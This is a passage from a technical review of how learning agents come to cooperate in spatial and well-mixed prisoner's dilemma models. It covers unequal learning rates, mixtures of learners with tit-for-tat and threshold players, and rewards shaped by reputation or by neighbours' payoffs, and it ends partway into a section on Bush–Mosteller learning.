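In most of the models so far, every agent learns by the same rule and at the same rate, but real populations need not be so uniform. Some agents can learn faster than others, some can learn while others imitate, and some can follow a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat. Each of these differences raises cooperation in at least one model. The clearest result on unequal learning rates comes from a well-mixed population, while the best lattice evidence concerns learners placed among players with fixed strategies. In both settings, cooperation depends on how strongly an agent's partners respond to what it does.

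### How responsive a partner has to be

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied a well-mixed population in which every agent plays long repeated games with every other agent. An agent that cooperates loses c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. (This b is not the temptation parameter of the lattice games.) Each agent's strategy is defined by its reciprocity, p, which is its chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated, and its forgiveness, q, which is its chance of cooperating after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat also has p = 1, but its q is between 0 and 1.

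The difference p − q is the agent's degree of reciprocity, which measures how much its partner's last move affects it. Suppose an agent cooperates in a fraction x of rounds. A partner with reciprocity p and forgiveness q then cooperates in a fraction q + (p − q)x, so the agent's average payoff is

b × [q + (p − q)x] − cx = bq + [b(p − q) − c]x

The payoff rises with x only if the partner's degree of reciprocity, p − q, is greater than c/b. The next table gives an example with b = 1 and c = 1/2, ignoring errors.

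| Partner | p | q | Degree of reciprocity | Payoff from always cooperating | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Very forgiving | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

A very forgiving partner cooperates so often that an agent gets a higher payoff by defecting against it. In the second row, the degree of reciprocity equals c/b, so the agent earns the same whether it cooperates or defects.

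The strict game with a temptation parameter of 0.1 has a cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 1.1, so its cost-to-benefit ratio is 0.09. A ratio of 1/2 corresponds to a temptation parameter of 1, the harshest strict game. Partners in Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulations therefore have to be much more responsive than partners in most of the lattice studies.

### Why slow learners matter in a well-mixed population

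Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with c/b = 1/2 and random starting strategies. At each step, every agent adjusts p and q in the direction that most rapidly increases its average payoff against the whole population. Its learning rate determines how far it moves. Both probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which allows for occasional errors.

When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat. The agents forgave about half of all defections and earned almost 0.5 per round, close to the maximum for mutual cooperation.

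At the start, only about one agent in eight has a degree of reciprocity above 1/2, so every agent gains by cooperating less. The best direction at first lowers both probabilities, and for each point of forgiveness an agent loses, it also loses between half a point and two points of reciprocity. The direction changes once most of the population defects, because an agent whose partners almost never cooperate rarely uses p, so lowering p hardly affects its payoff. Against a population that always defects, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity.

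Slow learners keep their reciprocity because they change little during the early phase, when reciprocity is falling. Given the same gradient, an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves 1/39 as far as one with a rate of 0.39. Fast learners lose both reciprocity and forgiveness first. When slow learners later lose their forgiveness, they can do so with little further loss of reciprocity.

Every simulated population then reaches a stage in which no agent forgives. At that stage, agents with equal rates have a higher average reciprocity than agents with unequal rates, but a lower maximum. The maximum matters because a single accidental act of cooperation between two highly reciprocal agents can start a long run of it. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, for an agent with p = 0.9 that never forgives, one partner of the same kind outweighs about 42 partners that always defect, whereas for an agent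 that always defects, that partner outweighs only one or two. The most reciprocal agents therefore lead one another to cooperate first, and the rest follow as their partners become more responsive. Forgiving then raises an agent's payoff again, and forgiveness increases until the degree of reciprocity falls to about 1/2.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates just after forgiveness collapsed. A population switched from unequal rates to a single, sufficiently low rate still reached generous tit-for-tat, while one switched from equal to unequal rates still ended in defection. Unequal rates had their effect before the switch, by preserving some highly reciprocal agents.

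The mathematical support is stronger for defection than for cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that an unforgiving population with too little reciprocity will end up always defecting, and the population with equal rates met their condition by step 1,900. Their corresponding condition for tit-for-tat applies only if forgiveness stays at its minimum, but it does not stay there. The evidence that strategies move toward generous tit-for-tat comes from simulation, and the movement is slow. After 25,000 steps, one agent was still exploiting the others' forgiveness. In a smaller population sampled from that one, the strategies kept moving closer to generous tit-for-tat over another ten billion updates.

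Unlike the independent learners on the lattice, these agents follow the exact gradient of their payoff against everyone's current strategy, without sampling or a table of Q-values. Their learning rate sets the size of each step in strategy, whereas a Q-learner's α sets the weight it gives to its latest experience.

### Disturbances, small populations and noise

Generous tit-for-tat is easy to disturb because its players earn the same whatever they do. If they all become slightly too forgiving, their degree of reciprocity drops below c/b and defecting earns more than cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that agents that share one strategy and have equal, sufficiently low learning rates cannot recover from such a change.

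They also displaced random fractions of a population of 250 agents by small random amounts, 500 times for each set of learning rates. No agent returned to full reciprocity when the rates were equal, but every agent in every population did when they were unequal, again because slow learners stayed reciprocal while the others defected.

The result is less reliable in small populations. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 25 starting populations for each combination of payoffs and spread of learning rates. With 1,000 agents, a sharp boundary separated the settings that led to cooperation from those that led to defection. The outcome varied between starting populations when there were only 10 agents, and under many settings only a small or moderate share of populations cooperated. A wider spread of learning rates allowed cooperation at a lower ratio of benefit to cost, though in some games no spread was wide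 enough.

Reciprocators can also persist without unequal learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave every agent the same rate and added a small random change to each strategy update, the population also settled near generous tit-for-tat. The random changes spread out the agents' strategies, so some agents can become highly reciprocal by chance. Wolfe and Plotkin also cite McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2022), who found that a large population of gradient learners cooperated when its members met and updated one pair at a time.

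Of 1,000 isolated pairs of noisy learners, 98.9 per cent had fallen below 5 per cent cooperation by step 1,240. By contrast, learning noise helped Barfuss and Meylahn's pairs, but those agents could take their own last action into account and so learn win-stay, lose-shift, which a strategy made up only of p and q cannot represent.

### Learners beside tit-for-tat players on a lattice

Researchers can also put reciprocators on the lattice from the start, rather than wait for some agents to remain reciprocal. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, Sheng and colleagues mixed Q-learners with tit-for-tat players on a 100 by 100 lattice. They used the strict game with b = 0.1, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Since each player uses one action against all four neighbours, a tit-for-tat player picks one neighbour at random and copies its last action.

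Each learner sees how many neighbours cooperated last round and what it did itself. This lets it link its actions to the responses they bring, which the plain neighbour-counting table does not. Even with this information, a population made up entirely of learners reached a cooperation level of only about 0.29, while one made up entirely of tit-for-tat players stayed near its starting level of 0.5.

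When half the agents were learners and half played tit-for-tat, the cooperation level rose to about 0.86. It would have been about 0.40 if the two groups had behaved as they do separately. Sheng and colleagues saw no obvious clusters in this mixture, so they rule out spatial reciprocity as the explanation. They attribute the rise to learners discovering that tit-for-tat neighbours answer defection with defection.

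Learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours came to prefer defection in every state. With one such neighbour, they began to cooperate, and with two or more, they preferred cooperation in every state. The payoffs may explain why two are enough. Cooperating lowers a learner's payoff by 0.1 in each of its four games, or 0.4 in total. Each tit-for-tat neighbour copies the learner one time in four, so cooperating raises that neighbour's chance of cooperating next round by 25 percentage points. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 0.25 × 1.1 × 0.9, or about 0.25, to the learner, so two such neighbours together more than make up for the 0.4.

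| Tit-for-tat neighbours | Cost of cooperating now | Expected gain next round, discounted | What learners came to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | Defection in every state |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Cooperation in some cases |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Cooperation in every state |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.74 | Cooperation in every state |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.99 | Cooperation in every state |

This is the c/b condition applied to a neighbourhood. With two tit-for-tat neighbours and two unresponsive ones, the average degree of reciprocity is 0.125, which is above the c/b ratio of 0.09. With only one tit-for-tat neighbour among the four, the average falls to 0.0625. The calculation leaves out responses that last longer than one round, which may be why some cooperation appears even with a single tit-for-tat neighbour.

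It also helps explain why cooperation grows with the share of tit-for-tat players. If these players are placed at random and make up a quarter of the population, about 26 per cent of learners have at least two of them as neighbours. The figure rises to 69 per cent when they make up half the population and 95 per cent when they make up three-quarters.

When tit-for-tat players made up more than about 0.8 of the population, nearly everyone cooperated, even with only a handful of learners. Tit-for-tat players on their own favour neither action, because copying a random neighbour doesn't change the expected level of cooperation. A few learners that prefer cooperation can therefore gradually move the whole lattice towards it. Sheng and colleagues call the learners catalysts for this reason, but the learners cooperate only because their neighbours reciprocate.

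### Fixed roles and switching roles

Sheng and colleagues also had each agent choose randomly between tit-for-tat and Q-learning every round. When agents chose tit-for-tat a quarter, half or three-quarters of the time, cooperation became almost complete, higher than with fixed roles. In the long run it fluctuated, as learners drifted into defection and their neighbours' responses pushed them back to cooperating.

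Every agent in this version follows the same rule with the same probabilities, so cooperation does not require lasting differences between agents. Sheng and colleagues argue that switching helps by breaking up groups of neighbours who learn only from one another. Such groups keep defecting under fixed roles.

The one-round calculation does not explain all of this. Four neighbours that each play tit-for-tat a quarter of the time respond, on average, like one permanent tit-for-tat player, which the table suggests is too little. The agents' learned responses may make up the difference. Agents also keep updating their Q-values while they play tit-for-tat, so copying gives them experience of actions they would rarely choose themselves. A control in which agents acted at random for the same share of rounds would show how much this experience contributes.

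*Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that reciprocators can also harm cooperation. It uses the same lattice size, payoffs and learning parameters as the tit-for-tat study, but mixes Q-learners with players that cooperate only when at least a fixed number of their four neighbours cooperated in the last round. Players with a threshold of 0 always cooperate. Learners alone reached a cooperation level of 0.47, well above the 0.29 in the tit-for-tat study. Each learner has a Q-table with six states, one for each possible number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours, and its reward is the average payoff rather than the total.

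A learner can influence a threshold player only when its choice decides whether the threshold is met. If the player's other three neighbours each cooperate independently 47 per cent of the time, the chances of this are as follows.

| Threshold | Chance that the learner's choice is decisive | Learners under fixed roles, compared with learners alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Cooperate less |
| 1 | 15% | Cooperate less |
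| 2 | 40% | Cooperate more while threshold players are few |
| 3 | 35% | Cooperate more while threshold players are few |
| 4 | 10% | Cooperate less |

Learners cooperated more only at the two thresholds where their actions had the most influence. At thresholds of 0 and 1, overall cooperation still rose as Zhao and colleagues added threshold players, because those players nearly always cooperated. The learners took advantage of them. Higher cooperation in a mixed population is therefore weak evidence that the mixture has changed how any agent learns, unless the study reports each type of agent separately.

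At a threshold of 3, cooperation peaked when about 30 per cent of agents were threshold players. Beyond that share, threshold players increasingly had one another as neighbours and all defected, and the learners stopped trying to induce them to cooperate. No share of threshold players increased cooperation when the temptation parameter b was above about 0.18.

When agents switched randomly between learning and the threshold rule, the same changes became abrupt. At a threshold of 3, cooperation dropped from about 0.75 to 0.25 when agents used the threshold rule 33 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 41 per cent. At a threshold of 4, it collapsed at only 13 per cent. When roles are fixed, learners have different surroundings, so some can keep cooperating while others stop. When all agents switch, their surroundings are much more alike, so cooperation can collapse across the whole lattice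 at once.

Letting agents choose when to switch also gave mixed results. In both studies, these agents change mode whenever their payoff falls from one round to the next. With tit-for-tat as the alternative to learning, cooperation became almost complete but later fluctuated. With the threshold rule, cooperation was high but unsteady at thresholds of 2 or less and vanished at 3 and 4. A tit-for-tat player cooperates again as soon as it copies one cooperating neighbour, while a player with a threshold of 3 needs three cooperating neighbours at once, which is rare after cooperation has collapsed.

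### Learners mixed with imitators

Imitators respond to their neighbours' payoffs, so they reward cooperation less directly than tit-for-tat players do. There is also less evidence on mixing imitators with learners. Sheng and colleagues report that Han and colleagues combined imitation with the aspiration-based Bush–Mosteller rule and found more cooperation in some settings. *Reinforcement learning explains various conditional cooperation* (2022) finds that a mixture of Q-learners and Fermi imitators cooperates more than imitators alone. This does not show whether the mixture also cooperates more than learners alone.

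In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed reinforcement learners with Fermi imitators on scale-free hypergraphs, networks in which agents interact in groups and a few agents belong to many groups. The reinforcement learners reduced cooperation when the dilemma was mild and increased it when the dilemma was severe. Smaller groups cooperated more.

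The reversal makes sense given how the two types behave separately. In a mild dilemma, imitators can sustain high cooperation, and learners reduce it by discovering that defection brings a higher payoff. In a severe one, imitators may all end up defecting permanently, whereas learners keep trying cooperation.

Averaging alone would give the same pattern. Suppose imitators cooperate 90 per cent of the time in a mild dilemma and never in a severe one, while learners cooperate 30 per cent of the time in both. If neither type influenced the other, an equal mixture would cooperate 60 per cent of the time in the mild game and 15 per cent in the severe one. Learners would appear to reduce imitators' cooperation in the mild game and raise it in the severe one. To show that the two types change each other's behaviour, a study has to compare the mixture with this kind of average. Cooperation in the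 tit-for-tat mixture on the lattice exceeds that average by a wide margin.

### Whether unequal learning rates would help on a lattice

Researchers studying the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice seem to have given all the Q-learners in a population the same learning rate. Wolfe and Plotkin cite one related result by Meng and colleagues (2024), who found that on networks, differences in how often agents update their strategies favoured cooperation when the agents also differed in their number of neighbours, which they do not on a lattice.

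Their mechanism may not carry over easily to a lattice. In a well-mixed population, every agent plays against the few highly reciprocal ones, so a small minority can influence everyone. On a lattice where one agent in ten is highly reciprocal and these agents are placed at random, about 66 per cent of agents have none as a neighbour. However, neighbouring slow learners could support one another without having to affect the whole population. The mechanism also requires agents to have some reciprocity to preserve, and Q-learners with a self-regarding state have none.

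Evidence from other settings suggests that unequal learning rates can hinder cooperation. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies pairs of agents that choose actions by minimising expected free energy instead of learning Q-values. Cooperation is generally most likely when their learning rates are close, although the pattern is irregular. These agents reach lasting cooperation only if both happen to cooperate at the same time, which is harder when one adapts faster than the other. Unequal rates might also disrupt Banchio and Mantegazza's spontaneous coupling, which similarly depends on two agents returning to cooperation almost together.

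The closest spatial test is in Zhang and Zhao's *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026). They placed 448 permanent cooperators and 192 permanent defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produce a resource that everyone consumes, and crowding lowers everyone's payoff. Each agent uses Q-learning to decide whether to stay or move to a neighbouring patch.

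| Cooperators' learning rate | Defectors' learning rate | Total payoff of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, random movement | No learning, random movement | 2,199 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,977 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1,783 |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 1,599 |

Total payoffs were lowest when cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors. In that case, the agents formed crowded bands that travelled around the ring. No agent can change type, so the experiment doesn't test whether unequal learning rates would make agents cooperate. Zhang and Zhao found that the rates that produce travelling bands change with further training, so a result measured after a fixed amount of learning may not last.

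A lattice experiment would have to separate the effect of unequal learning rates from the effect of low ones. For Wolfe and Plotkin's agents, lowering every rate by the same factor should mostly make the population follow the same path more slowly, as long as the steps are small. For Q-learners, a lower rate also makes estimates steadier, which can change the outcome even when all agents share the same rate. Li and colleagues found that a lower shared rate generally favoured cooperation on their lattice. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied lattice agents that give more weight to their neighbours' payoffs when those neighbours have good reputations. They found cooperation only when the learning rate was low and the discount factor high.

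In other models, raising the shared rate increased cooperation. This happened in Ku and colleagues' larger neighbourhoods and in *A memory-based spatial evolutionary game* (2024), which mixes Q-learners with a second type of player called profiteers. *Dynamic-sensitive cooperation in the presence of multiple strategy updating rules* (2018), whose spatial agents do not use Q-learning, likewise finds that the level of learning activity can matter even when all players share it.

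An experiment could compare a lattice where half the agents have a learning rate α of 0.02 and half have 0.18 with three uniform populations, at 0.02, 0.18 and the average, 0.1. The 0.1 population alone would not be enough, because the slow half of the mixed population might cooperate more only because slow Q-learners generally do. If the mixed population cooperated more than all three uniform ones, the difference in rates would itself be helping. A further experiment could give the agents a Q-table that includes their own last action and measure how strongly slow and fast learners respond to their neighbours. This would show whether slow learners preserve reciprocity on a lattice as they do in a well-mixed population.

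## The case for rewarding agents for reputation or their neighbours' payoffs

An independent learner's reward includes what it gives up by cooperating but not what its neighbours gain. Some researchers think this is why learners defect, so they add the neighbours' payoffs or a bonus for good reputation to the reward. The game's payoffs stay the same, but agents no longer learn from their own payoffs alone.

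### How much weight on the neighbours is enough

Suppose an agent with four neighbours plays the strict game and learns from

reward = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × neighbours' mean payoff

where each payoff is an average over four games. If the agent cooperates instead of defecting, its own payoff falls by b. Each neighbour gains 1 + b in one of its four games, so the neighbours' mean payoff rises by (1 + b)/4. Cooperating brings the higher reward when w(1 + b)/4 is greater than (1 − w)b, which simplifies to

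w > 4b / (1 + 5b)

The threshold is 0.27 at b = 0.1, 0.40 at b = 0.2 and 0.67 at b = 1. Above it, cooperating gives an agent more immediate reward than defecting, whatever its neighbours do. The agent's reward no longer has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, so it can cooperate without valuing future rewards, remembering past rounds or being in a cluster of cooperators.

The weight has to be this large because three-quarters of each neighbour's payoff comes from games the agent does not play. *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2011) counts only what the neighbours earn in their games with the agent. For the strict game, its formula gives a threshold of b / (1 + 2b), which is 0.08 at b = 0.1 and never more than a third.

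Their players usually choose the best response to their neighbours' current actions, rather than keeping Q-values. When they gave no weight to others' payoffs, they defected throughout the prisoner's dilemma. When they weighted both players' payoffs equally and there was little noise, the lattice settled into whichever arrangement gave the highest total payoff. Players who cared only about others' payoffs did worse in some games that pose no problem for selfish players, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

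### Why chessboards appear

Two studies of Q-learners rewarded partly for their neighbours' payoffs report a chessboard pattern, with cooperators and defectors on alternating sites. In *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation* (2022), Fan, Song and colleagues gave agents a self-regarding state and a reward that rises with both their own and their neighbours' payoffs. These agents need to know what their neighbours earned but not whether those neighbours cooperated. Cooperation rose markedly, and cooperators survived alongside defectors even when the temptation to defect was high.

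In *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) let agents observe their neighbours' actions and payoffs. Sharing payoff information again raised cooperation, and the chessboard pattern emerged at a suitable strength of sharing.

The weak game would produce this pattern. The payoff an agent gives up by cooperating in that game grows with each neighbour that cooperates, so the weight needed to make cooperation the better choice depends on the neighbours, unlike in the strict game.

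| Cooperating neighbours | Weight needed, strict, b = 0.1 | Weight needed, weak, b = 1.1 | Weight needed, weak, b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | any above 0 | any above 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

At b = 1.4 and a weight of 0.3, an agent gets more reward by cooperating if at most one of its neighbours cooperates, and by defecting if more do. This is a snowdrift game, in which the best reply is to do the opposite of one's neighbours. On a square lattice, all agents can do this at once by forming a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors. *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning* (2024) confirms that Q-learners form such patterns in the snowdrift game itself.

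If the two studies used a weighted average in a weak game, their chessboard patterns imply that the weight was below the value at which the dilemma disappears entirely, which is 0.62 at b = 1.4. A larger weight should have produced full cooperation.

A fixed bonus for cooperating has a similar effect in the weak game, because it can exceed the payoff an agent loses by cooperating when one neighbour cooperates, but not when four do. This probably explains why Li and colleagues found a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors when reputation made up an intermediate share of the reward. In their model, reputation also set the agents' exploration rates.

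Fan and colleagues suggest that agents form the chessboard because it increases their payoffs. It does give them more than universal defection, where every payoff is zero. But each game on a chessboard pairs a cooperator with a defector, so the average payoff in the weak game is b/2, or 0.7 at b = 1.4, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. Szabó and Szolnoki show that a chessboard gives the highest total payoff only when T + S is greater than 2R, which the usual definition of the prisoner's dilemma rules out.

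### Letting reputation set the weight

In the 2026 study of reputation by Zhao and colleagues, the weight w is the average reputation of an agent's four neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than a fixed value. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation by a fixed step, and defecting lowers it by the same step. The agents play the strict game and observe their neighbours' actions, payoffs and reputations.

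Zhao and colleagues derive the same threshold, 4b / (1 + 5b), and show that over time the reputation of steady cooperators approaches 1 and that of steady defectors approaches 0. An agent's weight is then the share of its neighbours that cooperate, which makes it possible to calculate where the dilemma disappears.

| Cooperating neighbours | Weight on neighbours' payoffs | Cooperating brings more reward at once when |
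|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.25 | b is below 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | b is below 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | always, for b up to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | always |

This reverses the calculation that plain learners face at a border. A cooperator on a flat border has three cooperating neighbours, so it does better to keep cooperating however large the temptation b is. The defector opposite has only one cooperating neighbour and does better to keep defecting unless b is very small. The reward therefore holds clusters together without copying.

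In the simulations, populations could reach full cooperation up to b = 0.42. Near b = 0.47, some runs ended in complete defection and others with about 80 per cent of agents cooperating, depending on the random starting conditions. Clusters that survived an early wave of defection then spread across the lattice.

The immediate reward cannot account for all of this. The population starts with half its agents cooperating and an average reputation of 0.5, and under those conditions cooperating gives the higher immediate reward only when b is below 0.33. At b = 0.42, an agent with two cooperating neighbours loses about 0.03 in reward by cooperating, so later rewards have to make up the difference. The agent's better reputation may lead its neighbours to give more weight to others' payoffs, and so to cooperate more. That would fit the finding that cooperation at this temptation requires a high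 discount factor.

Zhao and colleagues say that reputation changes how agents use social information and is not an incentive to cooperate, because the payoff matrix stays the same. But a Q-learner responds only to its reward, and their threshold is the point where that reward starts to favour cooperation. For an agent among cooperators, it makes no practical difference whether reputation is called an incentive.

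### Paying agents for their own reputation

Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, used a simpler design that ignores the neighbours' payoffs. Their agents have a self-regarding state and play the weak game. Reputation follows the basic rule of Li and colleagues, moving up or down by 1 point a round on a scale from 0 to 100, and each agent learns from

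reward = (1 − β) × payoff / (4b) + β × reputation / 100

An agent needs to know only its own payoff and reputation, and it could track its reputation by counting its own actions. Its neighbours don't treat it differently because of its reputation. In effect, this method rewards agents directly for having cooperated.

Cooperation rose with the reputation weight β at every temptation tested. This is expected at β = 1, because the game's payoffs no longer count. At lower weights, the results depend on the discount factor γ, and the reward formula largely explains why. Cooperating instead of defecting leaves an agent's reputation 2 points higher, and the difference lasts into later rounds as long as reputation stays between its limits. The total benefit is then 0.02β / (1 − γ), while the agent loses payoff only in the current round. An agent with four cooperating neighbours has the most to gain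 by defecting. For such an agent at b = 1.05, the weights needed for the benefit to outweigh the loss are as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Reputation weight β needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 |

These figures assume that the agent's Q-values capture the whole lasting benefit, but they capture it only roughly because the Q-table has no entry for reputation. The figures still match the simulations well. With β at 0.6 and γ at 0.6, just above the required weight, Du and colleagues saw small, broken clusters of cooperators. The clusters were large and connected when γ was 0.9 and β was still 0.6.

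When the discount factor γ reached 1, the clusters stopped growing and defection became more persistent, so an intermediate value worked best. Du and colleagues say this happens because expectations about the distant future obscure the immediate advantage of reputation. But that advantage lasts, so an agent that cares more about the future should value reputation more.

The update rule suggests another explanation. When an agent repeats an action, the action's Q-value approaches its final level more slowly the closer γ is to 1. The approach is ten times slower at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9, and at γ = 1 there is no final level, so the Q-value rises for as long as the action brings reward. An agent that defects early can then build up a Q-value for defecting that its rare trials of cooperation never overtake. Recording the Q-values at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 would show whether agents stop valuing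 reputation or keep defecting because of this early lead.

Even at fairly high weights, this design leaves agents some incentive to defect. An agent with a reputation of 100 loses only 1 point by defecting once and regains it by cooperating in the next round. At b = 1.05 and β = 0.6, that defection lowers the reputation part of its reward by 0.006 and raises the payoff part by 0.019 if all four neighbours cooperate. This may partly explain why small groups of defectors persisted inside the cooperating areas.

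### Agents that learn to rate one another

Each of the two reputation rules above counts every act of cooperation as good. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn what to count as good. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward, gives each of 400 agents on a lattice two neural networks. One chooses between cooperating and defecting, based on the reputations of the agent and its neighbours. The other rates each neighbour after seeing what the neighbours did. An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives, between 0 and 1, and its reward is

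reward = [β + (1 − β) × reputation] × payoff

Here β is the weight on the agent's own payoff, so a lower β gives reputation more influence. With β at 0.6, an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps 60 per cent of its payoff, and one with a reputation of 1 keeps all of it.

The rating network learns from how well the agent did with each neighbour compared with its average across all of them. The formula as printed adds these differences over all the neighbours, which always gives zero, so the simulations presumably used each difference separately. Training also penalises the network for disagreeing with other agents' ratings of the same neighbour, and a small penalty worked best. To improve its ratings, an agent has to work out how they change its neighbours' behaviour. This requires access to the neighbours' decision networks, so these agents are far from being independent learners.

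The agents learned to rate defectors close to 0 and cooperators much higher. If the ratings were perfect, the formula would reward cooperation more than defection only for agents with enough cooperating neighbours. The next table compares the number of cooperating neighbours needed with the cooperation levels that Ren and colleagues report for T = 1.33 and S = −0.33, which is the strict game with a temptation parameter of 0.33.

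| Weight on own payoff, β | Cooperating neighbours needed, out of four | Cooperation level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.04 |

With β at 0.6, the dilemma disappears for agents inside a cluster or on its flat edge but remains for everyone else. It never disappears for an agent surrounded by defectors, which gets a negative payoff if it cooperates. Because reputation multiplies the payoff, a good reputation makes that loss larger. At T = 1.37, cooperators had an average reputation of only about 0.75. At that level, even three cooperating neighbours are not quite enough to remove the dilemma. Cooperation had fallen to 0.15.

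Ren and colleagues argue that the method also works by helping cooperators to cluster. Their own comparison of population structures points the other way:

| Who plays whom | Cooperation level, T = 1.30 | Cooperation level, T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, 3 neighbours | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Lattice, 4 neighbours | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Lattice, 8 neighbours | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Well-mixed, 4 opponents per round | 0.99 | 0.98 |
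| Well-mixed, 8 opponents per round | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With four opponents each, agents cooperated far more in a well-mixed population, where they had no fixed neighbours, than on a lattice. Both cooperators and defectors form clusters on the lattice, and agents in the defecting clusters never have enough cooperating neighbours to make cooperation worthwhile. In a well-mixed population, no agent stays among defectors for long once most agents cooperate. The number of partners affected cooperation in both kinds of population.

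Learning how to rate others also seems to add little. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned ratings with fixed rules. At T = 1.30, cooperation was 0.82 with learned ratings and 0.80 with image scoring, which rates an agent good if it cooperated and bad if it defected. Simple standing, which rates anyone who cooperates as good and is lenient towards some defections, did worse than the learned ratings at T = 1.30 but better at T = 1.37 (0.37 compared with 0.15), although Ren and colleagues write that the learned ratings always did better. Stricter rules produced almost no cooperation. Most of the method's effect therefore comes from tying the reward to reputation, however the ratings are made.

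### Whether this explains cooperation or assumes it

All these designs face the objection that they build cooperation into the rewards. If w is above 4b / (1 + 5b), cooperating is the better-rewarded action, and a simulation in which agents learn to cooperate shows only that the learning rule works. The puzzle was how agents rewarded only for their own payoffs come to cooperate, and these agents are also rewarded for reputation or their neighbours' payoffs.

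Defenders can reply that people in real societies care about others and about reputation, so a model that leaves out these concerns is no more neutral than one that includes them. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which gossip and the threat of exclusion made groups of people more cooperative. Szabó and Szolnoki note that biologists had already used the same modified payoffs to describe games between relatives, where natural selection can favour helping. For artificial agents, the designer chooses the reward, and an engineer who wants them to cooperate has no reason to leave out their effect on one another.

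The reply is convincing for engineering and for describing populations that already have such concerns, but it does not explain how the concerns arise or last among learners. In a lattice of cooperators playing the strict game with b = 0.1, an agent that stopped counting its neighbours' payoffs would learn to defect and earn 1.1 per game instead of 1. With Ren and colleagues' method at T = 1.30, making 10 per cent of the population indifferent to reputation cut cooperation from 0.82 to 0.35, and making 30 per cent indifferent eliminated it. With 30 per cent indifferent, about a third of the remaining agents have fewer than three neighbours who might cooperate. These agents also learn to defect, which leaves the rest with even fewer cooperating neighbours.

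One could answer the objection by letting the agents' concern for others change along with their behaviour. *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024) does this with imitators. Each agent either cares only about its own payoff or also counts its neighbours' payoffs, and it can copy both a neighbour's preference and that neighbour's action. A selfish agent may therefore become other-regarding because a neighbour with that preference has earned more. Nothing comparable exists yet for the Q-learners above, whose designers fix either the weight or the rule that sets it.

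The objection has less force where reputation provides information without changing the reward. Ren and colleagues tested this by setting β to 1, so that agents could see reputations but learned only from their own payoffs:

| Cooperation level | T = 1.1, S = −0.1 | T = 1.3, S = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputation as information only | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Reputation as information and in the reward | 1.00 | 0.98 |

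In the milder game, agents that learned only from their own payoffs cooperated almost completely, presumably because neighbours defected against agents with bad reputations. This form of learned reciprocity requires only that agents can see one another's ratings. In the harsher game it failed completely, and agents cooperated only with the modified reward.

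## Whether the results hold across learning algorithms

Most of the evidence for learned reciprocity, and much of the evidence on noise and socially shaped rewards, comes from tabular Q-learning. If cooperation depended on its particular update rule, the explanations based on this evidence would apply less widely than they appear to. This is hard to test because studies that use a different algorithm usually also change what the agents observe, what rewards they receive or whom they play.

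### Bush–Mosteller learning

A Bush–Mosteller agent has no discount factor and no estimates of future reward. It keeps one number, p, its probability of cooperating. After each round it compares its payoff with a fixed aspiration A, and the difference sets a stimulus between −1 and 1:

s = tanh[β × (payoff − A)]

The parameter β controls how strongly the agent reacts. If the agent cooperated, p moves a fraction |s| of the way towards 1 when s is positive, or towards 0 when s is negative. After a defection, the directions swap.

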